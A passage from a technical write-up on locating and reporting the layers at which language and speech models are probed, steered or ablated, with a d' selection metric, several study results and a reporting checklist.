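These results are compatible with Nadaf's. Billa's vectors represent a particular answer, so they work best once the state has coordinates that the unembedding can read, and the lens then measures almost the same property that makes steering succeed. A function vector represents a task, so it must be added early enough for later layers to carry out that task.

A measure based on the steering vector itself can also narrow the search. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, projected the training states onto the steering direction and measured how well the examples with and without a behavior separated:

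$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the two groups' averages along the direction, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. A high value means the groups overlap little. The measure uses only this direction, whereas an ordinary probe can be fitted to any direction in thousands of dimensions that separates the examples.

Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviors, including sycophancy, in three models. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest $d'$ and keeping the best raised the median to 97%, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. Results for longer answers were similar. Some cases were much worse than the median. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the layer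 with the highest $d'$ raised the success rate from 36% to 48%, while steering at the best layer raised it to 80%.

The same geometry was less useful for individual examples. When $d'$ was high, a state's position along the steering direction helped predict whether steering would work on multiple-choice questions. These predictions were unreliable for longer answers.

An ordinary probe may be too powerful to distinguish between layers. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking* (2026), a study of Chameleon-7B, the probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers. A probe restricted to one direction was informative over layers 0–15, but it didn't single out layer 5, where editing along that direction had the largest effect.

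In speech models, the relationship between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering depends on the model and the property. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports that probes for a speaker's sex or gender in Whisper worked best at layer 9, while steering worked best at layer 23. Across layers, probe accuracy and steering benefit had a rank correlation of almost zero. For age in HuBERT, another speech model, probes worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, and the correlation was 0.64.

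Deleting information, or ablation, can identify yet another layer. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, probes were most accurate several layers after the point where ablation did the most damage, possibly because the layers in between had already used the information. Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch between causal tracing and weight editing, so results from one intervention may not identify the best layer for another.

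Readability can therefore help in choosing layers to try, especially when the reader uses the same directions as the planned intervention, but the intervention still has to be tested at those layers.

### How to report a depth

A layer number is much easier to interpret if researchers report the following details with it.

- **Position:** Name the token and the exact state, including whether it comes before or after normalization. Jiang notes that common software returns Pythia's last state after the final normalization, while an edit to the last block changes the state before it. A probe and an intervention could then act on different vectors under the same layer number.
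- **Reader:** Describe the probe or lens, its training data and its label. The label might be the correct answer, the model's eventual answer or the next word. If several layers tie for the highest accuracy, report all of them.
- **Controls:** Compare a probe with one trained on shuffled labels and with a predictor that sees only the input. Compare an ablation with the removal of equally many random directions, preferably ones that carry a similar share of the state's variation. After an ablation, train a new probe to check whether the information is gone.
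- **Contrast:** Name the rival answers and say how the compared prompts differ. A swap between prompts that differ in one fact can't show when the model stops responding to another.
- **Intervention:** State what was replaced, what replaced it, at which layers and how strongly. Say whether success means any change in the output, a change to a particular answer or a shift in the logit difference.
- **Spread:** Report how the depth varies across examples as well as its average. *Where to Steer* (2026) describes a method that predicts a separate steering layer for each prompt, which would have little purpose if one layer suited them all.

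Suppose again that the toy model's two signals are equally likely and that one prompt in ten has the veto flag set. A report could then read as follows. At the last position, a linear probe recovers the signal with 100% accuracy from layer 1 on, compared with 50% for guessing. The logit lens's top token stabilizes at layer 2 in 50% of runs, layer 3 in 45% and layer 4 in 5%. The average is 2.55, but no run stabilizes at that value. In the run with $s = +1$ and $r = 0$, replacing the last position's state at any layer from 1 on with the state from a run with the opposite signal changes the output. If the other run differs only in the veto flag, the replacement changes the output only when made after layer 4.
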